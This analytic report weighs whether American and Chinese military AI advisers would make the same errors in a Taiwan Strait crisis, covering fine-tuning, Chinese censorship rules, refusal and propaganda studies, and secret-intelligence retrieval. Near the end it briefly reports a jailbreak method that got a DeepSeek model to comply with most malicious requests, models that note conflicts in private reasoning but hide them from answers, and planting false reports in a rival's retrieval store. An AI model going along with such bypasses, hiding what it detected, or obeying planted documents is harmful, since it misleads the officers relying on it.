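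Both studies tested Qwen 2.5, one using a version with 7 billion parameters and the other a version with 72 billion. The smaller version took China's side in disputes, and the larger one answered moral questions like an American. These results would be compatible even if the versions were the same size, just as a person can hold liberal views on divorce and still think their own country was right to shoot down an intruding aircraft.

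Bladon and Bent measured how far post-training moved each model, whereas Haslett and colleagues measured where finished models ended up. A model can move a long way towards China and still be nearer to the United States on most questions, particularly if it moved on one kind of question and was compared on another.

The evidence does not support a neat split in which American values come from a shared base model and post-training adds the national part. Haslett and colleagues suggest that post-training may itself be a source of the American values, because developers everywhere train their models to be harmless, and Americans care more than Chinese respondents about the statements on harm. Other possible causes are English text, which makes up about half of the internet, and distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Haslett and colleagues call all of this speculation,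 since developers keep their training data secret.

If they are right about harmlessness, post-training can make rival models more alike as well as less alike. In a crisis, two advisers that both assume leaders dislike harming civilians as much as American survey respondents do might both underestimate a leader who does not. This is a guess about the models' mistakes, which a values survey cannot test.

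### Do fine-tuned models still make the same mistakes?

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) looked at errors directly in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned eight base models, including ones from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, on the same 900 or so sentences of financial news to label each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Many pairs of models made correlated mistakes on new sentences, and the correlation was more widespread than among image-recognition models in a similar test. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' similar internal design, but the shared training sentences could explain it just as well, as could a few ambiguous sentences that would confuse anyone.

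If Washington and Beijing fine-tuned different base models on similar collections of military history, that common material could still lead the models to make the same errors.

Li and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned from the same base, which is closer to the sceptic's question. They fine-tuned each of the eight bases separately for four tasks: two kinds of financial sentiment, emotions in Twitter messages, and the topics of news articles. They then tested whether a base that produced an accurate model for one task also produced an accurate one for another. For the sentiment and emotion tasks, bases with higher error rates on one task largely had higher error rates on the others. The news task followed this pattern less closely.

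This shows that a poor base model tends to produce poor fine-tuned models, even for different jobs. The evidence is a correlation between average error rates across only eight base models, and averages cannot show whether two models fail on the same question. To settle the matter, someone would have to fine-tune one copy of a base model on American material and another on Chinese material, then give both the same questions about crises.

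*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to those a staff officer would ask. The 113 yes-or-no questions came from a 2025 forecasting tournament and included whether Greenland's government would announce a date for an independence referendum by July. Four of the five models were ordinary commercial or public ones: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The fifth was OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b, which had been further trained by reinforcement learning on a separate set of forecasting questions.

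GPT-5 and Kimi gave forecasts close to Gemini's. Grok and the fine-tuned model were further away, although their accuracy was comparable. Aitchison and colleagues measured the distance between forecasts, which is not an error correlation. Distance and accuracy together do reveal something about shared error, because the truth cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from another:

average of (A − B)² = average of (error of A)² + average of (error of B)² − 2 × average of (error of A × error of B)

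The average product of the two models' errors equals the covariance of the errors plus the product of the models' average errors, so it also includes the effect of any constant bias they share. Suppose two forecasters each have an average squared error of 0.16. If the squared gap between their forecasts averages 0.04, the product of their errors averages 0.14. If the gap averages 0.10, the product falls to 0.11. If accuracy is equal, forecasters who disagree more must share less error.

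Aitchison and colleagues score forecasts with logarithms, so this applies to their models only roughly, but their results from combining forecasts are consistent with it. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, on a scale where answering 50 percent every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Adding the fine-tuned model to the mix contributed about 2.7 points. The best set of five forecasts that Aitchison and colleagues found had two from the fine-tuned model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi.

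The fine-tuned model therefore probably shared fewer mistakes with the leading commercial models than those models shared with each other. This does not show that fine-tuning was the reason, because Aitchison and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-120b in its original form, which may have been just as different. Grok, which did not have this training, also differed greatly from the others.

Kimi, the only Chinese model in the test, forecast much as Gemini and GPT-5 did, while an American model with unusual training did not. This is some evidence against the expectation that advisers will differ by national origin. One Chinese model and 113 questions are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a government seeking independent advice should pay more attention to how a model was trained than to where it was trained.

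The fine-tuning in this study also had the advantage of rewarding forecasts that came true. A model that overestimated the chance of dramatic events would have repeatedly lost points and had to change its estimates. Training on a doctrine manual applies no such penalty. It teaches a model what its own side should do, but teaches it little about how often rivals who mobilise go on to attack.

### What the two armed forces are training

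The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes Pentagon discussions in March 2026 about letting AI companies train military versions of their models on secret material. The training would take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any secrets, officials wanted to test the models on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

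Some models already read classified documents when answering questions, but they do not learn from them. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* describes a plan to train models on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which would change their weights. According to the article, the expected benefit is better answers about situations that resemble past events the public never heard of.

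Engadget also relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that if the whole department used one such model, people without the right clearance might get secrets out of it. The Pentagon could respond by training separate models for different clearance levels, or by leaving out the most sensitive reports. The omitted reports could easily be the ones most useful for correcting a mistaken view of China's intentions.

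It is unclear whether any of this training has begun. In September 2026 the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic with several other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official's estimate that about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved to other companies' models. The article also mentions "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, but does not report any training on classified data.

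The contracts that have become public are for building tools for the armed forces in general. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. They cover prototypes for purposes including military decision-making, and tools now on classified networks are based on those prototypes.

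One document from the same release describes specialised OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that OpenAI calls the document an early draft and says it rejected the wording, while the Pentagon denies that the phrase is in any active contract. Even if OpenAI had agreed, such training would make a model more willing to answer a question like "Is this mobilisation a bluff?" but would not by itself make the answer more accurate.

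Chinese military researchers have published more about their fine-tuning, and much of it starts from American models. TRT World's *Keeping Beijing out of cookie jar* describes ChatBIT, an early example. Researchers from three institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) Academy of Military Science, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 100,000 military dialogue records. They wanted it to answer questions about intelligence and operations, and hoped to use it later for command decisions. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called this amount of data "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of text fragments in a model's original training.

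ChatBIT is old for an AI model, and no outsider has confirmed that the Chinese army used it. Still, it is a clear case of national fine-tuning that would leave most shared errors in place. Any misconception in Llama 2 about crises would have carried over into ChatBIT unless the fine-tuning dialogues corrected it.

More recent work copies American models indirectly. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that found PLA-linked researchers widely use distillation. In one case, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing could not safely put classified material into a foreign model, so its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks.

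Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, analysed over 60 of the papers and told Reuters that the researchers try to capture the American models' reasoning as well as their answers. That could reduce independence more than copying answers alone, because a student model that has learned how its teacher weighs evidence may repeat the teacher's mistakes on questions neither has seen.

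The cases in the review are mostly narrow, such as code summaries and content moderation, and none shows a Chinese crisis adviser copying an American one. Moonshot denies that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. A Chinese command may also use a domestic model without fine-tuning it. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a US congressional report on purchasing records that show the PLA seeking servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The records are evidence that the PLA uses these models, which it may or may not have fine-tuned.

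### Which shared errors could this training remove?

One government can reduce the shared error without the other's help. Let a be the fraction of the original shared error that remains in the American adviser, and b the fraction that remains in the Chinese one:

covariance of the errors = a × b × variance of the original shared error

In the earlier example, the variance was 0.7, and both fractions start at 1. If American training removes half of the shared error from the American adviser, the covariance falls to 0.35 even if China does nothing. As before, adding American loyalties unrelated to the shared error would leave the covariance at 0.7.

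National fine-tuning is most likely to remove mistakes that come from gaps in the public record. Panda and Reddie's example was that governments advertise their resolve and hide their doubts. Classified archives contain some of those doubts. If the Pentagon could assemble a few hundred past confrontations, each with good evidence of what the other side really meant to do, a model trained on them might learn that leaders who threaten often intend to stop. In the strait, that could lower its estimate from 70 percent towards 20.

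Evidence of real intentions is essential because most intelligence reports record what analysts believed at the time. A model trained on those beliefs would learn to imitate the analysts, including their mistakes.

Training on classified surveillance could also teach a model what is normal. Years of reports on Chinese exercises would show how often landing craft gather in coastal ports and then go home. Newspapers mostly cover the gatherings that alarmed someone, so a model trained only on them could overestimate the danger of a routine one. This error seems easier to correct than a mistaken view of leaders' resolve, because the exercises are frequent and their outcomes are visible.

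General overconfidence is a third possibility, if a government trains its adviser by rewarding forecasts that come true, as Aitchison and colleagues did with their fine-tuned model. Wars between great powers are much too rare to provide the training questions. Border incidents, military exercises and sanctions are common enough, but a government would have to hope that better judgement about them carries over to wars between great powers.

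National fine-tuning is less likely to correct errors that come from how the staff states its objective, because the fine-tuned model would receive the same instruction. League and Dawson suspected this kind of error in their wargame. Fine-tuning is also less likely to correct faulty reasoning that a Chinese model has copied from an American one, unless the new training examples happen to expose it. Teaching a model doctrine and political loyalty does not give it the missing facts in either case.

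A ministry could test the effect of its fine-tuning by putting questions whose answers it knows to three models: its original model, the fine-tuned version and an unmodified model from the rival country. If the fine-tuned version's errors covaried with the foreign model's as much as the original's did, the shared mistakes would remain, even if the advice had become more patriotic. Washington could easily get the third model, because Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download theirs.

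## Do China's ideological rules reach the advice its military would get?

China's army can decide how to fine-tune a model, but the companies that build Chinese models must follow political rules before the army gets a copy. If those rules change a model's answers about Taiwan or the United States, its advice to Beijing will differ from the advice Washington gets from its own model, even if the army doesn't fine-tune it. This depends on whether the rules affect military systems at all, and whether they change answers to the questions a crisis staff would ask.

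### What developers must do

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It also prohibits content that incites subversion of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity (Pan and Xu, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 2026). Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

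The technical details first appeared in National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) made them a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

Under the standard, developers must take a random sample from each source of training text (a website, data supplier or public dataset) and drop the whole source if more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" material. They check each source again after collecting it, then filter what remains. During training, they must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of their main measures of quality. The finished model passes if at least 90 percent of its sampled answers avoid all 31 listed risks, eight of which concern socialist core values.

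The 5 percent limit could keep nonpolitical knowledge out of a model. Suppose a foreign research institute's website has 1,000 articles on the Chinese armed forces, and 60 of them reject the Party's claim to Taiwan. If the developer's sample showed the same 6 percent share, the developer would have to drop the other 940 articles too, including any records of routine exercises. An American developer could keep them all. The rule would then add an error to Beijing's adviser and leave Washington's errors unchanged.

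Developers must also keep two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must answer. The second bank covers China's political system, image and history, among other subjects, so a model that refused everything about China would fail. This pushes developers towards politically acceptable answers, which users may find harder to notice than refusals.

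Another clause directs developers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". If most people who write about a crisis make the same mistake, a model that repeats it would satisfy this clause. The Chinese rules could therefore preserve some shared errors.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear how far Beijing can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. But Pan and Xu describe the regulator's campaign between April and July 2025, in which Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of sensitive content.

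### Are military systems exempt?

An AI adviser that only the army uses appears to fall outside these rules. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 excludes organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. The national standard likewise defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public".

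A closed military system hardly needs the exemption in Article 2, because it is not a public service. The exemption names companies, research institutions and various professional bodies but not the armed forces, though the list ends with "etc." and so could include them.

A better argument for the contrary reading is that a command might rent access to a commercial model. The standard covers companies that let customers' software send questions to their models through programmable interfaces. It also calls for extra protection for services used in public security and social governance, so having a government customer does not by itself exempt a service. The company would still have to follow the rules, and the army would get much the same model as everyone else. But most crisis work is probably too secret for a rented service. A command is more likely to run its own copy on a closed network,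 which is consistent with the PLA's search for servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen.

The PLA is the Communist Party's army, and even an exempt model may have to meet the PLA's own political requirements, which it need not publish.

### What a private copy would inherit

Running a model on a closed network removes the controls around it, such as keyword checks on users' messages and account suspensions. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it, which is a feature of the public product. But filtering the training text and training the model to refuse both change the weights, so their effects remain in every copy.

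CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, describes a study, R1dacted, which found that DeepSeek-R1 still censored its answers when researchers ran it on their own machines. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), reports that developers who built on Chinese foundation models struggled to remove the official line. An army could spend far more than most developers on removing it. It could also start from a base model, if the company has released one, which would avoid the refusals added in post-training but not the gaps that filtering leaves in the training data.

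How much ideology the army inherits also depends on which version of a model it copies. The China Media Project (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with its later update, R1-0528. On sensitive questions, R1 sometimes gave stock official answers but often attempted some depth, while R1-0528 was far more likely to repeat slogans.

### Refusals and propaganda in tests

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

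DeepSeek's model also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. Baichuan's model and ChatGLM, however, were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Other answers left out key facts or disputed the premise of the question.

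The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain all of the larger gap on sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test that predates the Interim Measures, refused least. Pan and Xu call this suggestive, but note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. They do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

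Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, looked for propaganda in answers to ordinary questions. They turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions without names, dates or places. They put each question to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). The table gives the percentage of the 7,200 answers that GPT-4o labelled as Chinese state propaganda.

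| Language of the question | DeepSeek-R1, all topics | o3-mini-high, all topics | DeepSeek-R1, geopolitics | o3-mini-high, geopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.8% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.4% | 1.6% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| English | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The language of the question mattered much more than whether the model was American or Chinese. When asked about geopolitics in simplified Chinese, DeepSeek's model produced propaganda in only six more answers out of about 90 than OpenAI's did, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of this propaganda is therefore common to American and Chinese models, probably because both were trained on text that contains it, which fits the evidence Osmonbekov reported on state media in training data. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found signs of Chinese censorship in every model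 it tested.

However, an American staff would normally ask in English and a Chinese staff in Chinese. Even the same model could then give them different answers, with the propaganda appearing only in the answers to the Chinese staff.

Hostility towards the United States did depend on the model. GPT-4o detected it in 15.6 percent of DeepSeek's answers on geopolitics in simplified Chinese and 3.3 percent of those in English, but in none of the OpenAI model's answers in any language. If this hostility distorts predictions, the error affects only one side's advice.

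These labels are a rough guide. GPT-4o was about 80 percent accurate in a pilot test, and one person checked small samples of its judgements. An answer counted as propaganda if it showed even a slight sign of it on any of five scales, one of which covered the use of slogans, so a correct answer that contained an official slogan could have counted.

US government tests found a similar pattern. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, at 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese.

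NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) then tested a Moonshot model on a larger set of questions. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Because the questions changed, the two evaluations cannot show a trend. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers only capability and cost, so it does not show whether the pattern holds for that newer model.

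NIST is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, as its announcement about DeepSeek includes the Commerce Secretary's boast that American AI "dominates". Huang and most of the other researchers in the propaganda study work at Taiwan AI Labs in Taipei. But Pan and Xu, who work at American universities, also found that models refused more often in Chinese. In their test, though, the model's origin mattered more than the language.

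### Which crisis answers would change?

None of these tests asked a model to predict what a rival government would do next. Pan and Xu's supplement lists all 145 of their prompts, and only three come close to subjects a crisis planner would ask about: Taiwanese exercises in 2011, clashes between China and Vietnam that year, and the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis. They classed the 1958 crisis as a historical event, a category Chinese models rarely refused to discuss.

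Baichuan's model refused questions about democracy movements most often, followed by ethnic issues, protests and religion. Sovereignty, including Taiwan and the South China Sea, ranked below these. The order differed slightly for the other Chinese models. Most of the heaviest censorship therefore falls on domestic subjects that military staff watching the Taiwan Strait could usually ignore.

The rules and tests suggest which of the staff's questions are most at risk, although nobody has tested these particular ones.

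| Question from Beijing's staff | Likely effect of the political rules |
|---|---|
| How far can these missiles fly, and how much fuel does the fleet need? | Little or none |
| How often do mobilisations like this end without an attack? | Possibly worse answers, if filtering removed the records |
| Would Taiwan's population resist a landing? | Probably an answer that favours official claims about national unity |
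| Would backing down weaken the Party's hold on power? | Probably a refusal or a slogan |
| Are the American carriers here to attack or to deter? | Possibly a hostile reading of American motives |

Political training does not seem to damage a model's general knowledge much. NIST rated R1-0528, an update to R1, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, yet it scored 81 percent on difficult science questions, compared with 73 percent for the original. On a broad multilingual exam, it scored less than a point below the original. These exams do not cover military logistics, but the results make a general loss of factual knowledge unlikely.

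A sensitive word or association can still block a harmless request. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A logistics officer would notice such a refusal at once and could rephrase the request.

Distorted judgements about American motives would be harder to notice. In one example from Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's answer in simplified Chinese described the United States as an over-extended hegemon. Such propaganda could raise or lower Beijing's estimate of the risk of an American attack. A model that emphasised "hegemon" might overpredict an attack, while one that emphasised "over-extended" might interpret American threats as bluffs.

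Suppose China's ideological rules pushed Beijing's estimate in the strait up from 70 to 80 percent. The two advisers would then differ by 10 points, but Washington's error would still be 50 points and Beijing's would grow to 60. If the rules instead pushed Beijing's estimate down to 40 percent, they would cancel most of its error in this crisis. In another crisis, where the United States did intend to attack, the same downward push would make Beijing's estimate worse.

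The ban on harming the nation's image could cause a related mistake. A model trained to present China's actions as peaceful may not explain that the American carriers came because China's landing craft looked threatening. Washington's adviser would have no equivalent problem.

### Does the knowledge survive beneath the refusals?

China's ideological rules probably do reach much of the advice its military would get. Kimi, a Chinese model, agreed with far fewer of the Party's talking points in English than in Chinese. The same weights produced both sets of answers, so the model must have learned other accounts of many of these subjects. An officer might recover some of them by asking in English and translating the reply.

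Trained refusals can also be weak. NIST found that R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The test did not cover political refusals, which may be more robust.

Some knowledge may be missing from the models rather than suppressed. The claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist could be an evasion learned in training, but Pan and Xu acknowledge that models also invent facts about subjects on which they have little training data. They add that decades of censorship have removed much information about protests from Chinese text, so a model trained mainly on that text may never have learned it.

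A model trained to refuse a question can still retain mistakes about the subject, just as it can retain facts. Suppose both sides' models learned from the same strategy books to overrate leaders' resolve. If DeepSeek's model refuses to discuss whether Beijing would back down, that error stays hidden. An army that trained away the refusal to make the model more useful would still have a model with the error. The two sides' military models could then share more errors than their public versions appeared to.

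### Silence on one side

A refusal prevents one kind of joint mistake, since Beijing cannot follow bad advice that its model never gave. In the report's opening example, both advisers badly overestimated the danger on the same 8.4 percent of questions. If Beijing's adviser refused a random 36 percent of all questions, the rate at which DeepSeek's model refused Pan and Xu's political questions, that figure would fall to about 5.4 percent. Washington's adviser would still badly overestimate the danger on about 16 percent of all questions.

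The real reduction would probably be much smaller. Most of a military staff's questions are less sensitive than those in Pan and Xu's test, and a commander is unlikely to keep a model that refuses a third of the staff's questions. When a model does refuse, the staff has to rely on its own officers, who may make the same mistake.

Refusals can also distort measurements of error correlation. If a tester drops every question that one model refused, the result covers only the subjects on which both models answer freely and leaves out the sensitive ones. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer makes the two models look less alike, even if they agree whenever both answer. The tester should report the refusal rate separately and then try to estimate the correlation on the refused questions, for example by asking them in another language.

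### Washington's rules on political content

The United States also has political rules for AI, but they apply to what the government buys rather than to what companies offer the public. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its main example of an ideology to exclude is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so it might not cover a crisis adviser.

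The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 closes much of that gap. It makes objectivity a main criterion for buying models and rejects those whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. Unlike China's Interim Measures, the strategy applies directly to military systems.

Neither American document requires a model to defend a government position on Taiwan or to hold a particular view of China's intentions, so their direct effect on the two staffs' question is probably small. A developer might still overcorrect to please officials, for instance by training a model to avoid anything that sounds critical of American policy. That would add an American error much like the Chinese reluctance to harm the nation's image.

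The demand for truthful answers could in principle remove shared errors, while China's demand for political conformity is not designed to. Whether it does so depends on how the Pentagon tests for objectivity. If it scores models on whether they correctly predict the outcomes of real exercises and mobilisations, suppliers will have a reason to correct the mistakes that lead both sides to an estimate of 70 percent. But a model could pass a test based on questions about race and gender and still give the same estimate.

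## How far does secret intelligence pull each side's advice apart?

Fine-tuning and political rules shape a model before a crisis begins, but secret intelligence reaches it during the crisis, through retrieval. Each side has its own intelligence. Washington may have an intercepted call from a Chinese headquarters, while Beijing may have a source in the Pentagon. The sceptic has good reason to rely on this difference, because a secret report can correct a mistake both models learned in training. How much it corrects depends on the quality of the intelligence and on whether the two models interpret it the same way.

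### From a question to an answer

To set up retrieval, the operator copies reports into a store and splits them into passages. A program then gives each passage an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.

When a staff officer asks whether the other side's mobilisation is a bluff, the search program turns the question into an embedding too and ranks the passages by how closely they match it. In a classified store, it should also skip anything the officer isn't cleared to read. The program then adds the few closest matches to the model's input, along with the system prompt and the question. The model writes its answer using those passages and what it learned in training.

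The model receives only a small part of the stored intelligence. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2026), a large test of retrieval, allowed at most 1,000 tokens (word fragments), or a page or two of text. An intelligence service might hold ten years of reports on a single Chinese port, so it matters a great deal how the search program ranks them. A question about a mobilisation will match reports of other mobilisations better than it matches hundreds of reports of a quiet harbour. If both staffs use similar search programs, both models could receive an unusually alarming selection of their own side's secrets.

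The Decoder reports that American models already use classified material, for example to analyse targets in Iran. The Associated Press article *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reports that in May 2026 the American military also agreed with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. Neither article describes a model judging whether a foreign leader is bluffing, which is a different task from analysing targets.

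China's PLA has sought servers for its command system. A model running on them could search the army's own reports, though this is a guess based on the equipment.

### How separate intelligence shrinks a shared error

Suppose both models learned the same mistaken belief in training, and call its error E. Each side then collects its own intelligence, with errors I(A) and I(B) that are unrelated to each other and to E.

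Precision is the inverse of error variance, so a source with an error variance of 0.25 has a precision of 4. Let p be the precision of the prior belief, which is what the model would estimate without any intelligence, and let q be the precision of each side's intelligence. The most accurate way to combine two unrelated estimates is to weight each by its precision:

estimate = (p × prior belief + q × intelligence) / (p + q)

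The errors combine with the same weights. If w is the weight on the prior belief, p / (p + q), then:

error of adviser A = w × E + (1 − w) × I(A)

error of adviser B = w × E + (1 − w) × I(B)

Only E appears in both lines, so the covariance is w² times the variance of E, or w² / p. Each adviser's total variance is w² / p + (1 − w)² / q, which simplifies to 1 / (p + q). Dividing the covariance by the total variance gives a very simple result:

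error correlation = p / (p + q) = w

The error correlation equals the weight that each adviser gives to the belief they share. In the strait, both models start at 70 percent when the right answer is 20. Suppose that each side's intelligence points, on average, to the right answer, and that the prior belief has a precision, p, of 1. Imprecise intelligence, with a precision, q, of 0.25, would lower the estimates to about 60 percent. Intelligence as precise as the prior belief would lower them to 45 percent, and excellent intelligence, with q at 4, would lower them to 30 percent.

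The table applies the formulas with p = 1. "Badly" again means by more than one unit, and one unit here is the standard deviation of E.

| Intelligence | Total variance, each side | Covariance | Error correlation | Both overestimate badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| Thin (q = 0.25) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 7.8% |
| As precise as the prior (q = 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.3% |
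| Excellent (q = 4) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05% |

Separate intelligence makes both advisers more accurate and their errors less alike, because it lowers the covariance and total variance of their errors as well as the correlation. In the earlier example, separate loyalties lowered the correlation only by giving each adviser more errors of its own.

Good intelligence on one side lowers the covariance even if the other side's is poor. If Washington has excellent intelligence and Beijing's is thin, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, which is a quarter of the 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) it would be if both had thin intelligence.

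The table shows the worst case, in which the two models hold exactly the same prior belief. If their prior errors have a correlation r below 1, the final correlation is r × p / (p + q). Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured something close to r by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, giving them only the question and some background. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Using that figure for r gives a final correlation of about 0.62 with thin intelligence, 0.39 with moderate intelligence and 0.15 with excellent intelligence.

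The true value of r may well be lower than 0.77, because Spiro's measure also counts bad luck as error. If an event with a 30 percent chance happens, every forecaster who correctly said 30 percent is marked 70 points too low. All three models were also American and are now old. However, each overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average, and a correlation does not measure a constant bias like that.

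### When both models misread the evidence

The derivation assumes that the two sides' intelligence has no errors in common. But a model given a photograph of landing craft in a port has to estimate the probability of war itself, using what it learned in training about how states behave.

An estimate of 70 percent means odds of 7 to 3 in favour of an attack. New evidence multiplies those odds by the ratio of how often it appears before a real attack to how often it appears before a bluff. If landing craft gather before 90 percent of planned attacks and 60 percent of bluffs, the ratio is 1.5, and the photograph should raise the estimate from 70 to 78 percent.

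A model that learned from books full of threats and resolve might assume that only 20 percent of bluffers would go so far. Its ratio would be 4.5, and the same photograph would raise its estimate to 91 percent. If the American and Chinese models learned this assumption from similar books, both would make the same mistake, even though each side took its own photographs and kept them secret.

Suppose the case of excellent intelligence also includes such a misreading, identical on both sides and with a variance of 0.5. Neither model accounts for it, so each still gives its intelligence a weight of 0.8. The misreading then adds 0.8² × 0.5, or 0.32, to both the covariance and the total variance.

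| Excellent intelligence (q = 4) | Total variance, each side | Covariance | Error correlation | Both overestimate badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05% |
| Misread in the same way | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 3.6% |

The correlation returns to about 0.69, close to the 0.7 at the start of the report's opening example. Better intelligence raises it further. If q rises to 100, each model relies almost entirely on its intelligence, and therefore on its misreading of that intelligence. The covariance rises to 0.49 and the correlation to 0.98. More intercepts and sharper photographs would reduce each side's separate errors but not the error they share.

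A government could reduce the misreading by adding records of past mobilisations and their outcomes to the store, which would show the model how often landing craft had gathered and then returned to base. It could also store its analysts' interpretations with the photographs. The model would then rely less on its own interpretation and more on that of the analysts, who may or may not make the same mistakes as analysts in Beijing.

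The 0.5 figure is invented, and none of this shows how large the shared misreading is in practice. In the Greenland simulation, the coercion framing made all eight models more forceful, which is a reason to expect some shared misreading. But the simulation had no right answers, so the models may have been responding sensibly to the same news.

### Do models follow the documents they retrieve?

The derivation also assumes that each model gives the correct weight to the secret intelligence it receives. Experiments on documents that contradict a model's training suggest that models often will not, though results differ on whether they give such documents too much weight or too little.

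In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the Chinese models Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took exam questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models could answer reliably from memory. For each question, they had another model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer, then asked the question again with the document attached.

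The models switched to the document's wrong answer in most cases. They did the same on an older set of conflicting documents, but mostly rejected the more blatant false claims in another set, FaithEval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two Chinese models.

Only about a third of the answers mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. In a further test with realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted conflicts more often in their private reasoning than in their answers, so an officer who saw only the answer could miss a problem the model had detected.

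This partly supports the sceptic's case. If a document can override a fact the model has learned well, a secret report could presumably override a vague impression about leaders' resolve. But a false report could do so just as easily. If Beijing planted one in an American source's files, it would lower the correlation between the two sides' errors by making only Washington's adviser worse.

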